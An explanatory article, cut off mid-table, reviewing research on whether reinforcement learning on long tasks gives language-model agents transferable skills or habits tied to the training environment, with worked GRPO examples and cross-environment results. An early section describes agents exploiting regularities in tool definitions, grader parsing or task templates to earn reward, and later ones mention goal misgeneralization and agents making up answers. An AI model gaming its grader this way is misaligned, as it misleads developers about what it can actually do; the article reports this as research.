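# Whether training AI agents on long tasks teaches general agency or habits tied to the training environment

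## What is disputed and how transfer is measured

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers increasingly train such agents by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes the actions from higher-scoring attempts more likely. They use long-horizon tasks, such as fixing software or browsing websites, which take from about ten to several hundred dependent steps before anyone can judge success. Scores on those tasks go up, but researchers disagree about what the agents have learned and how much of it is useful elsewhere.

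Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a software library that makes some dates come out a month late. It lists the files, searches for the function that reads dates, opens two wrong modules before the right one, and writes a short script that reproduces the bug. It edits a line and runs the tests. Two other tests now fail, so it reads the error messages, undoes half of the edit and tries again. After forty steps, all the tests pass. That is within the typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns that Zhang (2026) gives in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. The paper also cites one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, in which agents averaged about 64 turns.

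Suppose the same agent now has a browser and must book a trip on an airline website it has never seen. It no longer has its file-search commands, and it has to deal with a calendar widget, a seat map, and a payment page that times out. What, if anything, that it learned from forty-step bug fixing would help it here?

One answer is that training on long tasks teaches transferable agency, meaning planning, checking and recovery that improve performance in environments unlike the training ones. An environment is the simulated or real setting in which an agent acts, with its tasks, tools, rules and grader. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, describes its general agent stage as building "a broad, transferable habit" of planning, calling tools correctly, reading results and recovering from errors.

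The rival answer is that training teaches an environment-specific prior, a tendency that helps only where the tools, formats, rules or graders resemble those in training. The results in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) favor transfer, but the paper also describes how an agent could acquire such a prior by exploiting regularities in the tool definitions, in the way the grader parses answers, or in the templates behind the tasks to earn reward. For example, the bug fixer might have learned that the faulty file nearly always has the same name as the failing test, which would help it a lot in training but not at all in the airline tasks.

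The two hypotheses come apart on some tests and not on others.

| Test, after training on bug fixing | If training built transferable agency | If training built an environment-specific prior |
|---|---|---|
| New bugs, same tools and grader | Large gain | Large gain |
| Same kind of work, different tools | Most of the gain survives | The gain shrinks sharply or turns into a loss |
| New domain, such as booking a trip | Smaller gain, but a clear one | No gain, or a loss |
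| An error that never came up in training | The agent looks for the cause and changes its approach | The agent repeats a remedy that worked in training, or loops |

A single training run can teach both general skills and habits tied to the environment. The same forty steps can teach an agent to rerun the tests after every edit and where the bugs usually are in its training tasks. This makes transfer hard to measure, because a habit that hurts performance elsewhere can hide a general improvement. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the available actions at every step, and found that one model came to depend on the list and did badly on a shopping site. If BabyAI had also improved that model's planning, the shopping score would show only the net effect.

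### Why the training does not choose between them

To train an agent, a developer supplies a task and a verifier, the program that checks the outcome of an attempt and so determines the reward. For a bug fix, the verifier might be a set of hidden tests. *Rufus-Air* describes a music-streaming environment in which the task is to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks, and the verifier inspects the database after the agent stops. The model attempts the same task several times, with some randomness, inside a harness (the software around the model that fixes its tools, prompts and control loop). Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and observations.

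An algorithm then compares the attempts with one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, as the dominant baseline for agents. It gives each attempt an "advantage":

A = (R − mean) / std

Here R is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at that task. Suppose two of eight attempts pass (Xi and colleagues used eight), with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the two passing attempts and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the other six, in proportion to these advantages.

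If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage rises to +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation increases advantages when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Hard tasks matter most to this dispute because a lone success is reinforced most strongly, whether it came from good planning or luck.

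A is also one number for the whole attempt. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRACO* that every decision in the episode receives identical credit, although successful runs contain redundant or lucky steps and failed runs contain mostly correct ones. In the forty-step bug fix, the steps spent on the two wrong modules get the same +1.73 as the script that reproduced the fault.

The advantage formula has no term for why a behavior worked, so it can reward a habit and a trick equally. If q is the pass rate among the attempts that contain a behavior, the average advantage of those attempts is (q − mean) / std. Suppose two of the eight attempts rerun the failing test after each edit, a habit any engineer would recognize, and one of them passes. Two others go straight to the file that shares the test's name, which works because of how somebody happened to build the tasks, and one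 of those passes. For both behaviors q is 0.5, so both get an average advantage of (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +0.58.

Variety in the training tasks can separate general habits from tricks that depend on the training environment. If file names match test names in only a fifth of the tasks, the trick of relying on that match stops working in the other four fifths and training updates stop favoring it there, while rerunning the test remains useful. Much of the disagreement is about how far variety can have this effect. Someone who expects transferable agency can argue that a long task in a varied environment leaves few tricks that work from start to finish, so the agent mostly learns general habits. A skeptic can answer that thousands of tasks built with one generator, one set of tools and one style of grader still share the features an agent could exploit. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026),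 in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, accordingly treat more diverse scenarios and entirely new environment structures as a route to broader generalization.

### Levels of transfer

Researchers use "generalizes" for very different degrees of change between training and testing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, distinguish variation in instructions, tasks, environments and domains. Their example of a generalizable agent trains only on Delta's website and can then book on Frontier's, which has different pricing, seat selection and payment. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, count moving from Amazon to eBay as in-domain. They reserve "cross-domain" for substantially different tools, states or goals, such as going from shopping to mathematics. By their standard, moving from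 Delta to Frontier would also be in-domain. They add that much of the reported evidence for RL generalization is in-domain, so it is worth checking how much the test tasks behind any such claim differed from the training tasks.

Four levels are enough to sort most experiments:

- New task: another bug, with the same tools and grader.
- New tools: the same kind of work through other commands, formats or harnesses.
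- New domain: booking instead of debugging. The tools nearly always change as well, and so does the background knowledge that the agent needs.
- Longer horizon: more dependent steps before success, which can come on top of any of the others.

Task length should be considered separately because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, finishes a forty-step task 45% of the time and a two-hundred-step task less than 2% of the time. An agent that can hardly recover from mistakes can therefore look competent on short tasks, and its weakness will show only on long ones.

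### Why held-out tasks from the same environment are not enough

Machine learning researchers usually check for generalization by training on some tasks and testing on others that were held out. This check can barely distinguish general agency from habits tied to the training environment. Mehta and colleagues held out 40 of their 403 tasks and treat the result only as a "pipeline check", because the 40 share the environment's regularities with the other 363. If file names match test names in training, they match in the held-out tasks too. Both hypotheses lead us to expect a large gain on held-out tasks (first row of the table above), so finding one should not favor either.

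The problem is older than agents. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. They found this in image recognition, medical prediction and language processing, and in some cases the models differed only in the random seed.

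A version of this dispute arose around 2019 over game-playing agents. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game with an unlimited supply of generated levels, in which the agent starts at the left and earns its only reward from a coin at the far right. Agents trained on 100 levels scored about 99% on those levels and 67% on new ones. With the better of two network designs, the gap nearly closed at 4,000 training levels (98% against 96%), but in a maze game it was still visible at 20,000. These agents had learned everything from the game itself. Pretrained language models reopened the question because their training text already includes many bug reports and a good deal about air travel. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) said that agents built on such models adapt to novel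 tasks "swiftly and robustly". If that is right, RL only has to get the model to use abilities it already has, such as planning.

Testing on new CoinRun levels caught agents that had memorized the old ones, but it could not show whether an agent had learned to get the coin or only to go right. The coin was at the right-hand end of every level, new or old, so both behaviors earned the same reward, and more levels from the same generator would not have distinguished them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

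Pretraining also makes tests in new domains harder to interpret. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of RL environments, reports minimal cross-domain benefit in areas such as abstract logic, which models encounter less during pretraining. An agent may therefore do well on an airline's website partly because its pretraining data covered airlines, and it may do badly on an obscure puzzle even if it has learned general habits.

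### Held-in gain, held-out gain and the transfer ratio

Held-in gain is the improvement over the starting model in the training environment. Held-out gain is the improvement in environments not used in training. Tasks from the training environment count as held-in even if the model never trained on them. Xi and colleagues report both gains, averaged over environments. The transfer ratio is the held-out gain divided by the held-in gain. A ratio of 1 means all of the improvement carried over, a ratio of 0 means none of it did, and a negative ratio means training made performance worse in the other environments.

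Gandhi and colleagues provide an example with several distances in one experiment. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 90 tasks in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps and unit tests check the result. They then tested it on new AppWorld tasks, on AppWorld tasks with unseen apps, and on the banking part of τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer. For the run that used ordinary pass-or-fail rewards from the unit tests, the success rates in percent were:

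| Test | Before | After | Gain (points) | Gain relative to new AppWorld tasks | Share of earlier failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AppWorld tasks | 69.4 | 80.0 | +10.6 | 1 | 35% |
| AppWorld, unseen apps | 49.7 | 59.9 | +10.2 | 0.96 | 20% |
| τ-bench banking | 15.8 | 17.6 | +1.8 | 0.17 | 2% |

The second row, where transfer to new tools looks almost perfect, is a mild test because the agent still writes code against the same kind of interface and unit tests still grade its work. Only the last row shows a held-out gain in the strict sense, and most of the improvement disappears there.

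The ratio is still a rough measure because it depends on how much room each test leaves for improvement. The final column, which gives the gain as a share of the model's original errors, makes unseen apps look considerably harder than the ratio of 0.96 suggests. The ratio can also mislead when a model starts near the maximum score in its training environment. If it gains two points there and two points on the held-out test, the ratio is 1 even though the model has learned very little. Small tests add noise. The banking test has 97 tasks, so 1.8 points is fewer than two tasks.

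The measured gain also depends on which starting model is used for comparison. Many developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates given trajectories, often from a stronger model, and then apply RL. A gain measured from the model before SFT combines the effects of both stages. Results also depend on how many attempts the agent gets. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. A rise in pass@1 without a rise in pass@k suggests that the agent has become more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

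The environment alone does not determine the ratio either. In the same experiment, Gandhi and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same 90 tasks, using a judge model that scored each attempt against written criteria and directed credit to the steps responsible. That copy gained 15.9 points on new AppWorld tasks and 4.6 on banking, a ratio of 0.29, compared with 0.17 for the first copy. The difference in banking is under three tasks, too small to support a conclusion, but it is in the direction expected if uniform credit helps preserve tricks specific to the training environment.

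## Five text environments: training in one, testing in the others

The most direct test of transfer is to train an agent in one environment, test it in several others, and repeat this with each environment as the one used for training. Xi and colleagues did this with five text environments and two model sizes. Their agents improved a great deal in the environment they were trained in, but only slightly, on average, in the others. Individual results in those other environments ranged from a gain of 18 points to a loss of 18 points.

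### The environments and the models

The tasks come from *AgentGym* (2024), a platform that offers many agent environments through one interface. The training software comes from a follow-up project, *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its agents did well in the environments where they had trained, and the paper named adaptation to new environments and unfamiliar tools as a key challenge for later work.

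| Environment | A typical task | Actions | Turn limit in training | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buy a black swimsuit in size medium for under $30 | Search, click | 10 | 3,930 | 200 |
| SearchQA | Answer a question with the help of a search engine | Search, answer | 5 | 4,000 | 400 |
| TextCraft | Make a Minecraft item from given recipes | Get, craft, check inventory | 15 | 444 | 100 |
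| ALFWorld | Find two tissue boxes and put them on the coffee table | 13 household actions, such as open, heat and clean | 30 | 2,420 | 200 |
| BabyAI | Go to the red ball in a grid world | Turn, move, pick up, go through doors | 10 | 810 | 90 |

The environments also differ in how much help they give. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every turn, while ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens." WebShop and BabyAI can award partial credit, and the other three score each attempt only as pass or fail.

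Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from September 2024. Each score is an average over eight attempts per task, with at most 20 turns per attempt.

### New tasks in a familiar environment

Before comparing environments, Xi and colleagues checked whether training on easy tasks improves performance on hard ones within the same environment. They sorted the tasks by how well the 7B model did on them before training. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on all the WebShop tasks raised it to 81.9, so the easy tasks alone produced over 90% of the gain from training on all of them. The effect was much smaller in SearchQA, where training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1.

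The agents also came to use fewer turns and tokens. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B agent needed 4.2 turns per task instead of 10.8, and wrote about 160 tokens instead of 625. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, although this order gave the best overall score in only five of their ten combinations of model and environment.

As with any test inside the training environment, none of this favors either side.

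### The cross-environment results

The table below shows how many points the 7B model gained or lost relative to its score before RL. Held-in gains are in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Mean held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Score before RL) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
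| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.2 |

The five held-in gains average 41.5 points and the twenty held-out results average 3.44, so the transfer ratio is 3.44 / 41.5, or about 8%. For the 3B model, it is 3.32 / 50.7, or about 7%.

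Taken at face value, a ratio of 8% means that most of what these agents learned was useful only where they learned it. But 15 of the 20 held-out results are positive, which is hard to reconcile with the view that training teaches only habits tied to the training environment.

### What the 8% hides

The ratio varies a lot with the training environment. It is 40% for SearchQA, 14% for TextCraft, 8% for WebShop, 5% for ALFWorld and −15% for BabyAI. SearchQA's ratio is high partly because the denominator is small, since even direct training there added only 15 points. TextCraft's held-out gain is larger than SearchQA's, though its ratio is lower.

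The test environment matters even more. About 60% of the total held-out gain came from tests in BabyAI, where agents trained elsewhere gained 10.6 points on average, roughly half of what an agent gained by training in BabyAI itself. On SearchQA and ALFWorld, agents trained elsewhere gained nothing on average. Xi and colleagues' explanation is that BabyAI and TextCraft need little background knowledge, whereas SearchQA and ALFWorld accept only exact actions and give little feedback on mistakes.

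Some of the BabyAI gains may come from agents taking fewer unnecessary steps. According to *AgentGym*, the BabyAI reward shrinks with the number of steps the agent takes, so an agent that learned only this habit would score higher without solving any more tasks. The habit is general, but it falls far short of planning.

Model size can also reverse the result. In 6 of the 20 held-out combinations, one model's score rose and the other's fell. TextCraft was the best training environment for the 7B model and the worst for the 3B model, whose scores in the other environments fell by 0.7 points on average. Xi and colleagues report one score per combination, with no spread over repeated training runs, so some of these reversals could be chance. The ICML 2026 version of the paper, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls transfer to unseen environments "unstable",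 which fits the scores better than "weaker", the word used in the earlier abstract.

### Search practice and shopping

The largest held-out gain came from training the 7B model on SearchQA, which raised its WebShop score by 18.48 points, about a third of the gain from training on WebShop directly. A plausible cause is that the model learned to search and read results better. Xi and colleagues compare two attempts at the same purchase. The untrained model pastes the whole instruction into the search bar, gets a page of irrelevant products, and picks one from the wrong category. The SearchQA-trained agent searches for the key details, finds the relevant facts in a long page of results, and buys the right item.

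This is transfer to a new domain, but the agent seems to have carried over skill with search engines rather than general planning. The same agent lost 9.8 points in ALFWorld, which has rooms and cupboards to look through but no search bar. The benefit was also smaller in the other direction, with training on WebShop adding only 2.1 points on SearchQA.

In another pair of attempts, an agent trained on ALFWorld and one trained on SearchQA both fail with their first searches on a SearchQA question. The SearchQA-trained agent makes its queries more specific and eventually finds the answer. The ALFWorld-trained agent keeps repeating nearly the same search, returns the same answers, and fails. ALFWorld's episodes were the longest of the five environments, so training there should have given the agent plenty of practice at responding to failure.

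Trained agents can recover in an environment they trained in. *AgentGym-RL* describes an RL-trained web agent that lands on a "Page not found" error, goes back, finds the search box and completes its task, while the untrained model clicks the same useless element about a dozen times. Together, these cases suggest that an agent can learn to recover in one environment and still be unable to in another. However, they are single attempts that the researchers chose as illustrations, so they don't show how often either behavior occurs.

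### BabyAI and the list of valid actions

After BabyAI training, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues blame the agent's dependence on the list of valid actions, which they say weakened its long-horizon reasoning and left it unable to reliably produce valid actions in other environments.

The WebShop prompt may have made matters worse. The version in *AgentGym* says the agent will receive a list of available actions every round, but the sample observation printed with it contains none. If Xi and colleagues kept that prompt, an agent used to choosing from a list would have been told to expect one but not given it.

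Their own data seriously weaken this explanation, though. The 3B model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The 7B agent also gained 5.6 points in TextCraft, which does not list the valid actions at each step either. Dependence on the list may still contribute, but it cannot be sufficient to cause a collapse.

Two Stanford students ran a controlled test of the explanation in a 2026 course project. They trained two copies of the 3B model in BabyAI with the same data and algorithm. One copy saw the full list of valid actions at every turn, and the other saw only a few fixed examples of the action format. If the list caused the transfer problem, the second copy should have done better in the other environments.

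| Success rate | Before RL | Trained with the list | Trained with examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, list shown | 27.3% | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| BabyAI, list withheld | 18.8% | 27.3% | 28.1% |
| ALFWorld | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Redesigning the interface made no difference to transfer. The copy trained with the list also performed about as well without it as the other copy did, so it had not become especially dependent on the list. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld left the score at 1.3%.

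They concluded that BabyAI's tasks cause the problem, not its interface. A BabyAI agent can usually succeed by spotting the target and going straight to it. In ALFWorld, one of their trained agents had to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. It went to the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato instead, and was still trying to heat or cool the potato at turn 26.

The experiment is well designed but too weak to settle the question. A success rate of 1.3% is one task out of the 80 the students sampled, so the score had no room to fall and a small rise would probably have gone undetected. The held-in gain was only 5 points, against 25 for the same model in the original study, which leaves little learning to transfer. The untrained model's scores also differ widely. Xi and colleagues measured 61.8 in BabyAI and 13.2 in ALFWorld. Most importantly, the collapse that needs explaining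 happened to the 7B model in WebShop, and the students tested neither that model nor that environment.

Both explanations describe an environment-specific prior, either choosing from a list or grabbing the nearest plausible object. Removing the list would fix the first, but fixing the second would require different tasks, which is more work for the developer.

### Adding more environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Forgetting was mild, with the score in the first environment falling by an average of 2 points across all pairs. An agent trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft, for example, scored 86.32 on WebShop, compared with 86.50 before the second stage.

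Xi and colleagues also say that, in the second environment, such agents score at least as well as an agent trained only there. In their detailed results, however, the score was lower in 15 of the 20 pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20. If the first environment had taught general planning and recovery, one might hope for an advantage in the second. The final scores show none, although many were already close to what direct training could achieve, and an agent could still have learned faster.

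Each pair leaves three environments unseen, which gives 60 held-out results. The average gain over the untrained model is about 3.8 points, barely more than the 3.4 points from training in a single environment. Some pairs did much better than average and others much worse. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.04, higher than training in either alone. Training in ALFWorld and then WebShop cut the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 49.7, although training in either alone had raised it. These results show that adding a second environment doesn't guarantee broader skills, but two environments offer too little variety to tell us much about training in twenty or a thousand.

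The order of training also mattered. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues attribute this to moving from an environment with detailed feedback to one with strict rules and little feedback. On WebShop, however, the reverse order scored 10.7 points higher, which a simple progression from easy to hard does not explain.

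Training on BabyAI still hurt WebShop performance in these experiments. Adding it after TextCraft reduced the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, but adding it after SearchQA lowered the score by only 2.7 points. Further training in other environments reversed some of the damage. When the BabyAI agent went on to train on SearchQA, its WebShop score rose from 10.3 to 33.7, above the untrained model's score. Training on TextCraft or ALFWorld instead raised it only to 18.0 and 13.6, respectively.

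Finally, Xi and colleagues trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed together. The two methods produced comparable final scores. The order of the environments made little difference to those scores, although agents forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA over the longer sequences. These results are useful to a developer who knows where an agent will work and can train it there, but they don't measure transfer, because no environment was held out for testing.

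### How the agents failed

Xi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, sort the failed attempts into eight types. One type, "confirmation bias", covers agents that become sure they have the answer, or have completed a step, and do not check. It made up more than 10% of failures in every environment, whether or not the agent had trained there. Long tasks supposedly teach habits such as checking, so this counts against the stronger claims that such training teaches transferable agency.

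In WebShop, the mix of failures changed with the training environment. Contradicting themselves, forgetting earlier results or repeating finished steps accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained in WebShop and 21.9% among those trained elsewhere. The agents seem to have kept track of their own progress mainly on pages they knew, although this sounds like a general skill. In SearchQA, guessing or making up an answer instead of searching accounted for similar shares of failures among agents trained there (23.8%) and those trained elsewhere (21.2%).

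These figures are shares of failures, so one type's share can grow because training removed other types. Xi and colleagues also suggest that agents become overconfident after training, but they compare trained agents only with one another. The untrained model may have been just as overconfident. Unlike some later experiments, theirs did not train agents specifically for recovery.

### How far the results reach

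Both models are small by current standards, and the environments are simple. In *AgentGym-RL*, OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on TextCraft and 94% on BabyAI, so these two tests would leave almost no room to measure transfer in a strong model. The tasks are also short. SearchQA agents had five turns in training, which is hardly enough to make a plan, see it fail and try another. The experiments are therefore better evidence about narrow training on short and medium tasks than about agents that work for hundreds of steps.

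Later work with small models is somewhat more favorable to transfer. *State2State* (2026) trains agents to reach states found by exploring an environment, without tasks written by people. It reports "promising" transfer between environments for Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, in tests that used ALFWorld and a simulated science lab. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of four tasks drawn from two game domains and reports gains in a simulated computer terminal not used in training. Neither result shows whether larger models would transfer more, but both suggest that the 8% partly reflects the training method.

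Training in one small environment may offer too little variety to teach transferable agency, but adding a second environment hardly helped, which supports skeptics of transfer. Neither side can tell which feature of an environment was responsible, because moving from WebShop to ALFWorld changes the tools, subject matter, feedback and task length all at once. Experiments would need to vary these properties separately to show which ones predict transfer.

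## Four environments: which properties of the training environment carry over

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training environment that help agents perform well in other environments. They trained agents in one of four text environments, tested them in the others, and compared the training environments that led to good results with those that led to bad ones. Early on, they found that as scores in the training environment rose, scores in the unseen environments mostly fell. They therefore asked instead which kinds of training lower those scores least. They call this loss the "generalization tax" in their title.

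### The experiment

Two of the environments, WebShop and ALFWorld, also appeared in the five-environment study. The third, Sokoban, is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The model reads the board as a list of coordinates. The fourth, SciWorld, simulates a science laboratory, with tasks such as finding out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity. Like ALFWorld, it has rooms, objects and typed commands, but it has more actions and longer procedures.

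Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, with GRPO for 150 steps. They repeated each run with three random seeds and averaged the last four saved versions of the model. Xi and colleagues blamed the damage from BabyAI on the list of available actions in the prompt. All four environments in this study include such a list, so its presence cannot explain differences between them.

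The original Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there had no room to fall. The researchers therefore prepared two starting points:

- The plain checkpoint had 20 steps of RL in WebShop, which brought its success rate there to 34.4%. It still failed at SciWorld, even after extensive RL.
- The warmed-up checkpoint had SFT on expert SciWorld trajectories, mixed with a smaller number that the plain checkpoint had produced in ALFWorld and WebShop.

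The table shows the change in success rate, in points, after RL in each environment. Held-in gains are in bold.

| Start | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (Score before RL) | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| | ALFWorld | **+47.2** | −19.2 | +1.5 | – |
| | WebShop | −15.0 | **+23.6** | +0.3 | – |
| | Sokoban | −5.3 | −19.4 | **+36.0** | – |
| Warmed-up | (Score before RL) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
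| | ALFWorld | **+60.6** | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| | WebShop | −4.9 | **+28.7** | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| | Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | **+35.7** | −5.0 |
| | SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | **+20.2** |

Sixteen of the 18 held-out results are losses, whereas Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains. The transfer ratio is about −27% from the plain checkpoint and −12% from the warmed-up one.

Part of the contrast may come from the starting points. The plain checkpoint had just learned WebShop in 20 steps, starting from almost nothing. Training in ALFWorld or Sokoban then erased much of that new skill, cutting its score to about 15%, but left it better at shopping than the original Llama. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) describes a test on a model without that WebShop training. Qwen2.5-7B, trained only on 6×6 Sokoban boards, improved in WebShop from 7.0 to 19.1. It also improved on two kinds of block-stacking puzzle,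 but not in math, and its score for writing database queries fell from 25.0 to 17.5. Training on the same puzzle can apparently help or harm shopping, depending partly on how much shopping skill the model already has.

### Richness and planning complexity

Liu and colleagues propose two properties to explain why some training environments do less damage. *State information richness* is how much information the agent must process to decide what to do next, measured as the average number of characters in a state. *Planning complexity* is how hard it is to make a multi-step plan that reaches the goal, measured as the average number of steps in an attempt, with every failure counted as 50 steps, the maximum. They calculated both averages from 128 attempts per environment by the warmed-up checkpoint.

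For robustness, they ranked the trained agents against one another in each held-out environment and added up the ranks, so a low total is good. Average losses put the environments in the same order:

| Trained in (warmed-up start) | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks | Average held-out loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 | 3.7 |
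| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 | 6.7 |

They interpret the two best environments as requiring both careful reading and long plans. WebShop has long pages, but the agent mostly goes through products until one matches. ALFWorld has more complicated tasks, but its descriptions are short and simple.

Four environments are very few for estimating a correlation. The abstract says that both properties "strongly correlate" with generalization, but the rank correlation in this table is only 0.4 for richness and 0.6 for planning complexity. Randomly ordering four environments would produce a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in five. The researchers also chose the properties after seeing the results, and they call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

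The amount an agent gained in training is a simpler variable and fits better. Agents that gained least also tended to lose least elsewhere, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Liu and colleagues noticed this pattern and tested it by training the Sokoban agents for 300 steps instead of 150. From the warmed-up start, these agents gained 68.4 points in Sokoban, more than the 60.6 from ALFWorld training, but they still lost less on average in the held-out environments (4.7 points against 6.7). The amount learned therefore does not fully explain the losses.

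The measurements are also crude. A six-by-six Sokoban board takes about 400 characters to describe, so most of the 3,114 characters are probably rules and instructions that stay the same at every step. The step count largely reflects failure. If the model solved 14% of the Sokoban puzzles, as it did in the main tests, failures alone would contribute 43 of the 44 steps. The more generous step limit may have let it solve a few more, but "planning complexity" here is still nearly the same as difficulty for this model, and a model can fail at Sokoban for reasons other than poor planning, such as misreading coordinates.

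Transfer can vary widely even when the training environment stays the same. In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, Minesweeper and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, then tested it in ALFWorld and WebShop. They compared GRPO with two related algorithms, all using the same win-or-lose reward. Training on Rush Hour changed the ALFWorld score from 30.2 to 27.9, 40.0 or 18.6, depending on the algorithm. Averaged over all games and both tests, the score started at 24.5 and ended flat or slightly lower, between 22.4 and 24.7. When the researchers also used a game-solving program to score each move, the average rose to 30.3, so better credit for individual steps improved transfer without any change to the games.

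*Gym-V* (2026), a study of visual environments, suggests that the breadth of skills a set of tasks requires could also matter. It bases this on single-turn tasks, however, and transfer among its multi-turn games was limited and sometimes negative.

### Why Sokoban did less damage than ALFWorld

From the warmed-up start, agents trained in Sokoban scored 13.0% on SciWorld, while agents trained in ALFWorld scored 10.0%. This is the most surprising comparison, because ALFWorld looks much more like SciWorld's laboratory than Sokoban's grid of boxes does. Liu and colleagues conclude that realism and similar wording are not the main factors. Their explanation is that Sokoban, like a laboratory, requires the agent to pick out the relevant facts from a long description and plan ahead. Since Sokoban and ALFWorld have similar step counts, this explanation depends mostly on richness.

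The comparison is awkward for both hypotheses. ALFWorld was the worst of the three preparations for SciWorld, though it should have been the best if RL mainly taught habits that help wherever the surroundings look familiar. A skeptic can reply that habits are more likely to cause errors when the two environments are similar. An agent trained on ALFWorld's commands may try them in SciWorld, which expects slightly different ones, whereas nothing in SciWorld would prompt an agent to answer "up" or "left".

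The results don't support transferable agency either. If Sokoban had taught planning that works anywhere, training on it should have raised the SciWorld score, but the score fell from 18.0% to 13.0%. Training in the simulated household lowered the score even more.

The Sokoban agents' advantage over the ALFWorld agents in SciWorld is fragile. Agents trained in WebShop scored 13.8% there, slightly better than the Sokoban agents, although WebShop has the lowest planning complexity of the four environments. After the longer training run, the Sokoban agents scored only 9.7% in SciWorld, about the same as the ALFWorld agents, though they still did better than the ALFWorld agents in WebShop (36.9% against 30.5%).

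### Adding irrelevant details

To test for causation, Liu and colleagues changed richness directly. They did not change planning complexity because it is hard to alter without altering the task.

The researchers added details irrelevant to the goal to the agent's observations, and kept the goals, actions and rewards the same. In ALFWorld, the agent might read that there is a rusty pan near the sink. WebShop pages got advertisements and unsuitable products, and Sokoban boards got objects such as a broken crate in an unreachable spot outside the walls. To choose the amount, they suggest adding more details until success in training drops noticeably. They then trained agents as before, except that only half of the attempts included the extra details when training began from the warmed-up start.

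The table gives average success rates, in percent, over the held-out environments.

| Start | Trained in | Before RL | After ordinary RL | After RL with added details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Plain | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
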